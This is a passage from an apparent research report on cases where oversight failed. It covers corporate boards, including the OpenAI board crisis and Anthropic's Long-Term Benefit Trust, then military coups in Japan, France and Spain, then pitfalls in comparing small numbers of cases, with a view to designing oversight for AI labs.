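The board was also able to act when it chose to. In October 2001, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director telephoned him, and he admitted to making $45 million. The board put him on leave the next day. The bad publicity may have influenced the directors as much as the figure did, but nobody stopped them. Enron's board had enough power but didn't spend the time or do the checking that its own controls required, so the case belongs in a database as consent without scrutiny. Coding it as an override would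 point designers to the wrong remedy. The distinction matters for AI labs because a White House commitment of September 2026 leaves audits to company boards.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had no working board for its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to override. It went bankrupt in November 2022 after he had diverted customers' money to his own trading firm. John Ray, who took over to manage the bankruptcy, told the court that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. Investors had put in well over $1 billion without obtaining board seats that would have let them monitor Bankman-Fried. FTX is therefore neither an override nor a case of board consent like Enron, whose directors met, received papers and voted. A database should still include such cases, coded as "no working overseer", because designers need to know how often companies reach that size without one. It should record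 any failures by FTX's regulators and auditors separately.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board investigated its chief executive and voted to dismiss him. On paper, few boards have been more independent of their chief executive. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the whole organisation, including the company that employed its staff and took investors' money. Investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, most directors were independent and held no shares in the company, and the board's duty was to a mission of benefiting humanity.

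On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed the other two, chief executive Sam Altman and chairman Greg Brockman, from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. Chief technology officer Mira Murati became interim chief executive. The board had expected Brockman to stay in his job, but he resigned within hours, and several researchers followed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had received almost no notice.

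On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors discussed resigning to make way for him, but the two sides didn't reach a deal.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, but that night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati, who had wanted Altman back. Microsoft then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them, which removed most of the personal risk of threatening to resign.

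On Monday the staff threatened in a letter to quit unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. About 500 people had signed it at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director three days earlier and now apologised for it. Some investors were also exploring legal action. The three remaining directors held out and were prepared to find out whether employees would really leave.

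Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

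The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusions that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board the same month. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

The case counts as an override, whether or not the board's decision was wise, because the decision did not bind the person it concerned. But Altman had no formal power to reverse it, and most of the pressure to do so came from employees, investors and Microsoft. The database needs a separate field for such allies, because a rule that restrained only the chief executive would not have applied to them.

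The reason the board lost is less clear. One explanation is that any board in its position would have lost, because OpenAI couldn't operate without its staff or Microsoft's money and computers. Another is that this board handled the dismissal badly. It gave the public a one-sentence reason, although Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages on Altman's conduct, as The New Yorker reported in 2026. The staff letter told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. Process tracing can't easily separate these explanations, since both would lead to a staff revolt.

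The number of signatures is also weaker evidence of support for Altman than it looks. Employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't back him. Nobody has shown how many signed for these reasons.

Hermalin and Weisbach's model partly explains the outcome at OpenAI. Altman's apparent value compared with any successor gave him the leverage to change the board's membership. But in the model, this bargaining happens before the board decides whether to keep or dismiss the CEO, whereas at OpenAI it happened after the dismissal and reversed it.

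### How investors removed Uber's founder

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, resigned as its chief executive on 20 June 2017, even though he had looked harder to remove than Altman. He and his allies held shares with extra votes, and he had the right to fill three seats on the board.

In February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, described sexual harassment at the company and managers who had protected the man she accused. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm to examine its culture, and the board adopted all of their recommendations in June. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, went on leave. A week later, two partners of the venture capital firm Benchmark brought him a letter in which five large investors demanded that he step down at once. He agreed after hours of argument.

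The five investors couldn't simply dismiss Kalanick, but they could make it very difficult for him to carry on, because together they controlled about 40% of the votes and Uber was likely to need more capital. OpenAI's directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman but no money to offer or withhold. Uber's employees also already knew the investors' grounds from Fowler's account and the Holder inquiry. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but this was less than a tenth of the workforce, and no company had offered to hire all of them.

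Investors forced Kalanick to resign as Uber's chief executive, and the board never voted on it, so Uber isn't a simple example of a board that successfully checked an executive. Kalanick also kept his board seat, and in September 2017 he appointed two directors without consulting the rest of the board. His influence fell only after the board agreed to abolish the extra votes attached to some shares, as part of an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank.

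In both companies the side backed by the main investors won, whichever side the law favoured. The cases also differ in how the staff reacted, how much the public knew beforehand and whether a rival employer was ready to hire. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered, or to conclude that boards can remove only executives whom investors want gone.

### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

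OpenAI later tried to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

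The Foundation's formal powers don't depend on the size of its stake. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. Under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

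These powers are stronger on paper than those of many shareholders, but the weaknesses of 2023 remain. The company still depends on its staff and on outside money. When the new structure began, almost everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Directors who had approved a decision on the company's board would have to overrule themselves to block it on the Foundation's. The main exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee.

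Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to enforce its original mission in court. He sued in February 2024, withdrew the case and filed a new one in federal court that August, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its founding agreement for profit. The judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but allowed some of Musk's claims to go to trial. In April 2026 Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board and award any damages to the nonprofit.

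A jury rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) valued the case at $150 billion. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its commitments. Someone coding cases for a database wouldn't treat Musk as a defeated overseer, because he was a former donor and a competitor with no formal duty to check the company. The attorneys general do have such a duty, and their part in OpenAI's change of plan in 2025 is a possible negative case.

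### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, another AI lab, has a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a single special share that entitles it to elect four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The pseudonymous author, loops, found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. But the agreement that governs the Trust is not public and may contain such a mechanism.

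In early October 2026 the Trust also lacked a majority in practice, because one of its four seats was empty and it had chosen only three of the six serving directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break ties, so he would have decided any vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three.

When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its seven co-founders were to receive 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported this from the company's filing of 26 October. The Trust would still elect most of the board, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, they would have a formal procedure for doing so, whereas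 a similar coalition of executives and staff at OpenAI in 2023 had to threaten to resign to override the board.

Hermalin and Weisbach's model would predict this arrangement for founders with an excellent commercial record. But this is weak evidence for the model, since founders of technology companies often keep control when they sell shares. The arrangement may also protect the mission, because investors who want faster profits can't outvote the founders. However, the Trust can't count on that protection in a dispute with the founders themselves.

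The sale took place in November 2026 and raised about $117 billion for the company after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The buyers included Google and Broadcom, which also supply the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale to put increasing pressure on the governance structure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the filing leaves the company some room to depart from its promise to put humanity first.

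The Trust's publicly known actions are appointments, such as its choice of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but there is no public record of it doing so. The trustees and executives may agree, the trustees may defer, or they may settle their disputes in private. Someone coding this case for a database would have to enter "unknown" for the outcome until Anthropic publishes the trust agreement and discloses at least one decision on which the trustees and the founders disagreed.

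## Case studies of militaries that escaped civilian control

An army that defies its government already has weapons, whereas a chief executive who defies the board needs allies who can withhold money or labour. The government seldom has a force of its own comparable to the army. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, describes the dilemma of wanting armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do only what civilians allow.

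In a coup, soldiers or other members of the state try to remove the government illegally. Civilians can also lose control more slowly, when the government stays in office but the army ignores decisions it dislikes, or ministers stop making such decisions. Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, placed both on one scale in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). It runs from legitimate influence, through pressure and blackmail, to replacing one civilian cabinet with another and finally to ending civilian rule. Coups are easier to find in historical records because they have a date and a winner. To find a slower loss of control, researchers have to look for particular decisions that the army defied.

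### Theories of why soldiers obey

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that the safest army is a professional one, whose officers have special expertise, feel responsible to society and see themselves as a distinct body. Under what he called objective control, civilians set the goals and leave military matters to the officers, who in return stay out of politics. Under subjective control, a party or class keeps the army loyal by tying it to the group's interests, so rival groups compete to capture it.

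Finer thought that professionalism could also push officers into politics. They may feel loyal to the nation rather than to the government of the day, or believe that only they can judge what defence requires. He held that officers must also accept civilian supremacy as a principle. When they don't, whether they intervene depends on motive and opportunity. Motives include the army's budget and its idea of the national interest. Opportunities arise when a government is unpopular or relies heavily on soldiers to keep order.

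Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, treats civilians as a principal and the military as an agent, much as Aghion and Tirole treat a board and its managers. Civilians choose how closely to monitor, and they monitor less when it costs more. Soldiers then choose whether to "work", meaning do what civilians want, or "shirk", which includes delay and evasion as well as open disobedience. In simplified form, they shirk if

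*G* > *d·q·L*

where *G* is what they gain by shirking, *d* is the chance that civilians detect it, *q* is the chance that civilians punish what they detect, and *L* is the cost of the punishment. As an invented example, let *G* be 10, *L* be 100 and *d* be 0.9. If civilians punish half of what they detect, the expected cost is 45 and soldiers obey. If they punish one case in twenty, the cost is 4.5 and soldiers shirk. Even perfect monitoring would raise it only to 5.

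The model therefore depends on whether civilians dare to punish officers. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two American generals to investigate when civilians do so. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur for insubordination during the Korean War, but Colin Powell kept his post after obstructing President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

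Feaver's theory is partly a reply to Huntington, who considered objective control crucial. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that, by many of Huntington's own measures, American civilians did not adopt objective control during the Cold War, which the United States still won.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines why some coups succeed once they have begun. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the view that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or the more popular side, as in an election. Officers fear civil war and the penalties for losing, so they join the side they expect to win. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him their political beliefs had little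 to do with their choice, according to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

A small model shows when such beliefs would matter. Suppose an officer values siding with the government at *v*, and ending up on the losing side would cost him *c*. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he joins it when

*p* > 1/2 + *v*/(2*c*)

With *v* at 10 and *c* at 100, an officer who prefers the government still joins the plotters once he puts their chances above 55%. If *v* is as large as *c*, he never joins. Singh's argument assumes that most officers resemble the first officer, so plotters should seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Senior officers find this easier because others believe them.

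### Manchuria, 1931

Japan kept a garrison called the Kwantung Army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, to protect the South Manchuria Railway and territory Japan leased there. In June 1928 some of its officers killed Zhang Zuolin, the region's Chinese ruler, by blowing up his train. Japan's prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, had been negotiating with Zhang, and he obtained the emperor's permission to court-martial the killers. The Japanese army's General Staff objected that a trial would reveal military secrets, and the war minister supported the objection. No court martial took place, and Tanaka's cabinet resigned in July 1929.

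Much of the evidence on what followed comes from the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), which tried Japan's wartime leaders and gave its judgment in 1948. One chapter, *Japanese Aggression Against China*, draws on diaries, telegrams and testimony. The tribunal was trying men for conspiracy, and the former ministers who testified had reason to stress how hard they had tried to stop the army. But some of the most damaging evidence comes from the officers' own admissions.

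By September 1931 rumours of a plot in the Manchurian city of Mukden, now Shenyang, had reached Tokyo. On 14 September the emperor warned the war minister, Minami Jirō, that the army's schemes must stop, according to *The Military Domination of Japan and Preparations for War*, by the International Military Tribunal for the Far East. Minami sent General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to Mukden with a letter ordering the garrison's commander to abandon the plot. The tribunal later found that Tatekawa was the plot's leader in Tokyo. He arrived on the afternoon of 18 September and dined with Colonel Itagaki Seishirō, the main organiser in Manchuria, who said he would hear Tatekawa at leisure the next day. Tatekawa later told a friend that he had not wanted to interfere.

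At about ten that night, Japanese soldiers set off an explosion on the railway. It did so little damage that the next train crossed the spot and reached Mukden on time. The army blamed Chinese troops and attacked their barracks at 11.30. When a Japanese consul urged Itagaki to negotiate, Itagaki asked whether the consulate meant to interfere with the right of military command, and another officer drew his sword. The garrison's commander, Honjō Shigeru, first heard of the fighting from a news agency and then approved a general attack.

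The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, learned of the attack from Minami by telephone early the next morning. His cabinet met at ten and resolved that the fighting must not spread, and the emperor agreed. But the cabinet couldn't give the army orders. The constitution placed the armed forces under the emperor's command, the chiefs of staff answered directly to him, and the war minister had the same right of access to him as the prime minister. Wakatsuki had to rely on Minami, who favoured what the Kwantung Army had done. By Wakatsuki's account, each day Minami showed him a line on a map that the troops would not cross, and they crossed it almost every day.

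The clearest override came on 21 September, when 4,000 soldiers of Japan's army in Korea entered Manchuria without the emperor's sanction, which regulations required. The cabinet controlled funding and could have refused to pay for the operation, but the next day it agreed to cover the cost, and the emperor then gave his sanction.

The Kwantung Army could still obey orders. On 27 November 1931 its troops advanced towards Jinzhou, four days after Japan's foreign minister had assured the American ambassador that they would not. They withdrew when the chief of the General Staff ordered their commander, Honjō, to pull back. They took the city in January 1932, after a change of government in Tokyo.

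Wakatsuki might have dismissed Minami, but he would have needed the army's help to replace him. In 1912 the army minister had resigned because the cabinet refused to fund two new divisions, and the army had declined to name a successor. The cabinet fell because the law required the minister to be a serving officer. The government relaxed that rule in 1913 and restored it only in May 1936, so a retired general could legally have served in 1931, but the army's three most senior officials still selected the minister.

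Wakatsuki's cabinet split over a proposal for a coalition that might restrain the army, and it resigned on 12 December. The next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, also tried to rein in the Kwantung Army. Radical officers pressed him to appoint General Araki Sadao as war minister, and Araki backed the conquest of Manchuria. Naval officers murdered Inukai in May 1932. By then the army had set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

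The plotters benefited from their disobedience. Honjō became the emperor's chief aide-de-camp and later a baron. In December 1934 Minami took command of the Kwantung Army, with Itagaki as its deputy chief of staff.

Historians disagree about how much the aims of the officers and civilian leaders differed. James Crowley argued that they had the same broad aims. If so, the cabinet lost less by letting the army decide than it seems, as in Aghion and Tirole's model when the principal and agent want nearly the same project. But the broken assurance over Jinzhou suggests that they disagreed about means. The emperor's warning of 14 September also shows that the army's superiors had objected beforehand, so their later approval doesn't prove that they had agreed all along.

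Orbach's *Curse on This Country* places the episode in a long history of disobedience by Japanese officers. Godart (2019), in a review of the book, lists three flaws that Orbach finds in the state. The emperor rarely stated his will, so officers could claim to be carrying it out. Almost everyone wanted the empire to grow, which made it hard to punish officers who had enlarged it or to give back what they had taken. Nobody had defined where expansion should end. Godart asks whether the navy, which operated under the same system, was less prone to disobedience. If it was, these flaws can't be a complete explanation.

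### Algiers, 1961

In January 1961 three-quarters of voters in a referendum approved President Charles de Gaulle's policy of self-determination for Algeria, then under French rule. On the night of 21 April, Foreign Legion paratroopers seized Algiers on behalf of a group of retired generals who wanted France to keep the territory. The generals' leader, Maurice Challe, had commanded French forces there until the year before. The rebels arrested the serving commander-in-chief, captured the radio station and announced that the army had taken control of Algeria.

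The rebels hadn't won over the rest of the army. General Henri de Pouilly, who commanded the region around Oran, refused to join and moved his headquarters out of the city. General Michel Gouraud, in Constantine, hesitated before siding with them. Other officers waited to see who would win.

On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television in his general's uniform and forbade every French citizen, and soldiers above all, to follow the rebels' orders. Conscripts, who made up most of the army in Algeria, heard him on transistor radios. Many then refused to obey rebel officers, and some sabotaged equipment or detained their commanders. Loyal pilots flew transport aircraft back to France, which left the paratroopers with fewer ways to reach Paris. Challe surrendered on 26 April, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

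It's hard to say how much the broadcast achieved by itself. Pouilly had refused before de Gaulle spoke, and the rebels were already short of allies. But the speech gave conscripts a direct order from the president, so they could disobey a nearby officer and still obey the state. They also learned that other conscripts had heard the same order.

In *When Coups Win*, Capozza argues that people gain influence in a coup from weapons, command and proximity, and that numbers alone add nothing. What happened in Algeria can be consistent with this, because the conscripts drove the trucks, worked the radios and carried arms inside the units that Challe needed.

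The French army had successfully pressured a government three years earlier. In May 1958, after settlers stormed the government building in Algiers, generals there demanded that de Gaulle take power. Paratroopers landed in Corsica, and officers prepared an operation against Paris. The government resigned, and parliament voted de Gaulle into office. On Finer's scale, this counts as the army replacing one civilian cabinet with another. Many politicians in 1958 regarded de Gaulle as an acceptable way out of the crisis, but in 1961 the generals had no comparable candidate, and de Gaulle was giving orders against them.

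### Spain, 1981

On 23 February 1981, just over five years after the death of Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, stormed parliament. They took the deputies and the cabinet hostage during a vote on a new prime minister. In Valencia, the regional commander, Jaime Milans del Bosch, put tanks and 1,800 men on the streets. A third leader, General Alfonso Armada, hoped to head a "government of national salvation".

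All three coup leaders claimed to speak for King Juan Carlos, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026). This helped them because many senior officers had served Franco and had little affection for the new democracy, but accepted the king as their commander-in-chief. Juan Carlos and his staff spent the evening telephoning regional commanders to deny that he supported the coup. In Madrid, General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci kept most of the powerful armoured division based outside the capital in its barracks and recalled units that had already left.

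Soldiers had occupied the state television headquarters but withdrew that evening. A crew reached the palace, and at about 1:15 a.m. the king appeared on screen in uniform and said he had ordered the authorities to defend the constitutional order. Milans sent his troops back before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

Many of the soldiers in Valencia were conscripts, as in Algeria, but they followed Milans's orders. The coup lasted less than a day, and the decisive refusals came from generals by telephone. Conscripts may therefore be able to obstruct a coup, but only if they have time and a clear counter-order.

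In February 2026 the Spanish government released 153 documents about the 1981 coup attempt, including orders to shoot to kill (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*, 2026). In one document, the plotters list as an error that they left the king free and treated him "as if he were a gentleman" (Spain in English, *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos*, 2026). The remark is good evidence that he wasn't part of the plot, because the plotters had no obvious reason to fake this regret to each other. It also shows that they regarded his freedom to communicate as decisive.

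The security services were less united. Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (2026) reports that six members of Spain's intelligence service took part. Questions remain about the government Armada planned to lead, according to Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026).

Tejero had helped plan an earlier coup in 1978, which other officers reported to their superiors. A military court sentenced him to only seven months, and he kept his rank. He received 30 years for the 1981 attempt.

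### How well the theories fit

Huntington regarded Japan's officer corps as highly political, so the Kwantung Army's seizure of Manchuria appears to support his theory. But the army defended its conduct by appealing to the independence of military command, and objective control offers officers independence in military matters. Huntington could reply that the army's officers had extended that independence into foreign policy. The Algiers putsch is harder for his theory to explain, because some of France's most skilled career soldiers rebelled and conscripts helped to stop them. If the paratroopers don't count as professionals because they entered politics, the theory comes close to being true by definition.

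Finer's account of motive and opportunity helps explain why officers acted when they did. Japanese officers resented cuts to the army and thought Manchuria vital to defence, and their distance from Tokyo gave them an opportunity. In Spain, officers were angry about terrorism and regional autonomy, and the prime minister had just resigned, which gave them an opening. But motive and opportunity don't explain why the Spanish attempt collapsed overnight. The French referendum result fits Finer's view that coups are harder to carry out where the public supports its civilian institutions.

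Manchuria best supports Feaver's model. Civilian leaders knew what the army was doing, since the foreign minister had heard of the plot beforehand and Wakatsuki saw each advance on a map. But officers had learned from the murder of Zhang Zuolin that disobedience carried little risk, so *q*, the chance of punishment, was close to zero. Tejero's second attempt, after a light sentence for the 1978 plot, fits the same pattern, although one man's behavior is weak evidence. The model is less useful during a coup, because plotters who win can remove the people who would have punished them. The chance of punishment then depends on who wins, which Singh tries to explain.

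Singh's theory fits the hesitation of French commanders and the importance of broadcasts in both failed coups. It explains little about Manchuria, where nobody had to choose between rival governments. The Spanish case also casts doubt on his view that officers' beliefs matter little. Alberto Oliart, who became defence minister days after the coup, recalled Quintana Lacaci saying he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered it. This suggests Quintana Lacaci acted out of loyalty to the king rather than a guess about who would win, and that civilian government survived partly because the king chose to support it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Juan Carlos had real authority over the generals that went well beyond his limited constitutional role.

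Orbach makes a similar objection using Japan's attempted coup of February 1936, in which junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several leading politicians. Senior generals wavered until the emperor explicitly ordered them to suppress the revolt. Orbach argues that almost nobody would support the rebels after this because officers believed the emperor's word was final. He also notes that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, where no figure had comparable authority. Someone who favors the coordination explanation could answer that the emperor's order let every officer know what the others would do. The revolt would collapse under either explanation, so distinguishing between them would require evidence of what officers expected before they chose a side.

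The Japanese government harshly punished the rebels of February 1936, and Godart notes that the revolts ended. But the army kept using the threat of another revolt to get its way, and in May it won back the rule that only serving officers could be army or navy ministers. In January 1937 the emperor asked Ugaki Kazushige, a retired general who as war minister had blocked an earlier coup plot, to form a government. The army refused to supply a war minister, so Ugaki had to give up. A list of coups would include the government's victory over the rebels but omit the army's veto of Ugaki.

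## Comparing a small number of cases

Process tracing can establish how oversight failed in one episode. To find out why it failed there but worked elsewhere, researchers often compare a few cases and look for what the failures have in common. Readers of a failure database would probably do the same, so its compilers need to know how such comparisons go wrong.

### Mill's methods

The best-known rules for comparing cases come from *A System of Logic* (1843), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Under the method of agreement, a researcher takes several cases with the same outcome and looks for the only circumstance they share, which is the presumed cause. Under the method of difference, the researcher compares a case with the outcome to one without it. If they differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the presumed cause or an essential part of it.

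The table below applies simple codes to five decisions from the earlier case studies. "Knew of a danger" means that the overseer's own officials had specific evidence of a danger when they made the decision.

| Decision | Overseen party was a company | Overseer knew of a danger | Overseer relied on the party for information | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FAA approves MCAS | Yes | No | Yes | Failed |
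| Japan's nuclear agency issues no order on tsunami defences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Japan's cabinet tries to stop the advance in Manchuria | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| The FDA lets Merrell sell MER/29 | Yes | No | Yes | Failed |
| The FDA holds up thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held |

The four failures share only one condition, the overseer's reliance on the party it oversaw for information, so by the method of agreement that reliance is the cause. Merrell's two drugs are the best pair for the method of difference. Their rows differ only in whether the FDA knew of a danger, so that knowledge would explain why oversight worked for thalidomide.

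Other rows contradict both of these plausible conclusions. The FDA also relied on Merrell's data for thalidomide, yet its oversight worked. Oversight failed in Japan even though the agency and the cabinet both knew of a danger.

*Small N's and big conclusions* (Lieberson, 1991) lists four assumptions that researchers must make to infer causes by comparing a small number of cases. Lieberson considers these assumptions normally inappropriate for social processes, and all four are doubtful when the cases are failed oversight institutions.

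1. Causes are deterministic, so a cause always produces its effect. If evidence of harm only makes firm oversight more likely, one agency that had the evidence and gave way refutes nothing.
2. There are no errors of measurement. Some FDA reviewers had doubts about MER/29, and a coder who counted doubts as knowledge would enter "yes". The two FDA decisions would then have identical codes and different outcomes.
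3. The outcome has only one cause. Boeing's concealment helps explain the FAA's failure, while Japan's cabinet knew what was happening but could not give the army orders. A search for one shared circumstance would miss both explanations.
4. Causes do not interact. Knowledge may help only an overseer that can act on it, as the FDA could when it stopped the 60-day countdown with a letter.

The method of difference also requires more control than historians have. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, explains that Mill designed it for experiments, in which a scientist removes the suspected cause and leaves everything else unchanged. Social scientists who say they use this method often apply the method of agreement twice, once to cases with the outcome and once to cases without it. Mill called this a separate, weaker method.

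Kurzman (2025) points out in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* that Mill explicitly rejected using either method in social science. According to Kurzman, few social scientists had heard of the methods in 1970, but within a decade they were standard. Mill preferred to study society with an approach modelled on astronomy. Astronomers can't experiment on planets, so they work out what a theory predicts and compare that with what they observe.

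### Geddes's test of a popular explanation

Studies that select on the outcome, choosing cases because they ended in the result to be explained, often have no contrasting cases. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined how this affected research on economic growth. Scholars trying to explain why some developing countries grew so fast had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions during their countries' fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy grow, for example by attracting foreign investment.

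Geddes gave each developing country a score for labour repression. A country scored 1 if its unions were free and strikes were legal and reasonably common. It scored 4 if unions were illegal or fully under government control, if strikes never happened, or if violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with growth in national income per person between 1960 and 1982. In the table, *r*² is the share of the variation in growth that a straight-line relationship with repression accounts for.

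| Countries compared | Relationship between repression and growth |
|---|---|
| The five well-known fast growers | None, though all five have fairly high repression |
| Seven East Asian countries | *r*² = 0.56, with more repression going with faster growth |
| A wide sample of developing countries | *r*² = 0.07, with a slightly negative slope |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | *r*² = 0.01 |

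Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, which nobody could have learned from the five success stories. The East Asian result misled scholars in a different way. Specialists had chosen those countries for their location, but this was nearly the same as choosing them for fast growth, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

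A database that contains only oversight failures has the same flaw as a study of only the five success stories, because it has no cases with the opposite outcome for comparison. It can make a feature that most overseers share look like a cause of failure, as with fee funding in the hypothetical list of 50 captured regulators. Adding more failures would make the pattern look more convincing without providing that comparison.

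The East Asian error is easier to make by accident. Someone compiling a database might take every case from aviation, nuclear power and offshore drilling because official inquiries have documented those industries well. Those inquiries usually follow disasters, so choosing industries for their records partly selects for failure.

Geddes also warns that a study's end date can distort its conclusions. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of inflation in Chile in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and suggested that rival groups would come to see that inflationary demands were futile. Later figures showed no sign of this. The criticism is a little unfair, because Hirschman had also allowed for the opposite outcome in a sentence that Geddes's quotation leaves out, as Collier and Mahoney (1996) observe in *Insights and Pitfalls*. But a database of oversight failures does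 face this danger. A coder who closed the OpenAI record on 20 November 2023, a day before the board agreed to take Altman back, would have coded the case as "held".

### Disagreements about the right comparison

Collier and Mahoney doubt that selection bias explains Geddes's East Asian result. Suppose a cause raises an outcome, and a researcher keeps only the cases with high outcomes. Cases where the cause is weak will stay in the sample only if something else has pushed their outcomes up. The remaining cases therefore make the cause look less important than it is. In Collier and Mahoney's illustration, the slope of the relationship falls from 0.77 to 0.18. Selecting fast-growing countries should have weakened any link between repression and growth, but Geddes found a stronger link in East Asia than elsewhere.

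They suspect that Geddes compared the wrong countries. They think a comparison must include the contrast that makes the outcome worth explaining, so a study of fast growth needs slow-growing countries. But researchers can reasonably leave out places where the causes probably work differently. The theory about labour was meant for two groups: fairly advanced countries producing for their home markets, and exporting countries at any level of development. Geddes's sample of advanced countries appears to omit Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, which belong to the exporting group.

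Collier and Mahoney also question how she coded Chile and Argentina, which count against the theory as repressive countries with slow growth. They argue that powerful labour movements contributed to economic crises there, and that these crises led to both the repression and the slow growth. They expect a substantial positive correlation among the advanced countries once the three Asian countries are added and these cases are recoded. But they offer this judgement tentatively, and researchers can easily rescue a theory by recoding the cases that count against it.

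The same cause may work differently in regulators, boards and armies. A pattern found across a database of all three could therefore combine unrelated processes, or hide a strong pattern that exists in only one of them. It would be safer to look for patterns within each kind of overseer before pooling the cases.

Collier and Mahoney also describe a risk for case studies in particular. Extreme outcomes often result from unusual combinations of causes, and researchers who uncover such a combination may overestimate its importance in ordinary cases. For example, the combination of circumstances behind the 737 MAX may explain that failure well but be a poor guide to other certifications. Process tracing doesn't solve this problem, because it gives researchers more detail about the same unusual cases.

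Sekhon objects to another of Geddes's tests. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign military threats helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes tested this claim on Latin American countries whose villages and ruling classes resembled those in Skocpol's theory. She counted defeats in war that involved invasion or loss of territory, and checked whether a revolution followed within 20 years.

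| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat within the previous 20 years | 1 | 7 |
| No such defeat | 2 | All other periods |

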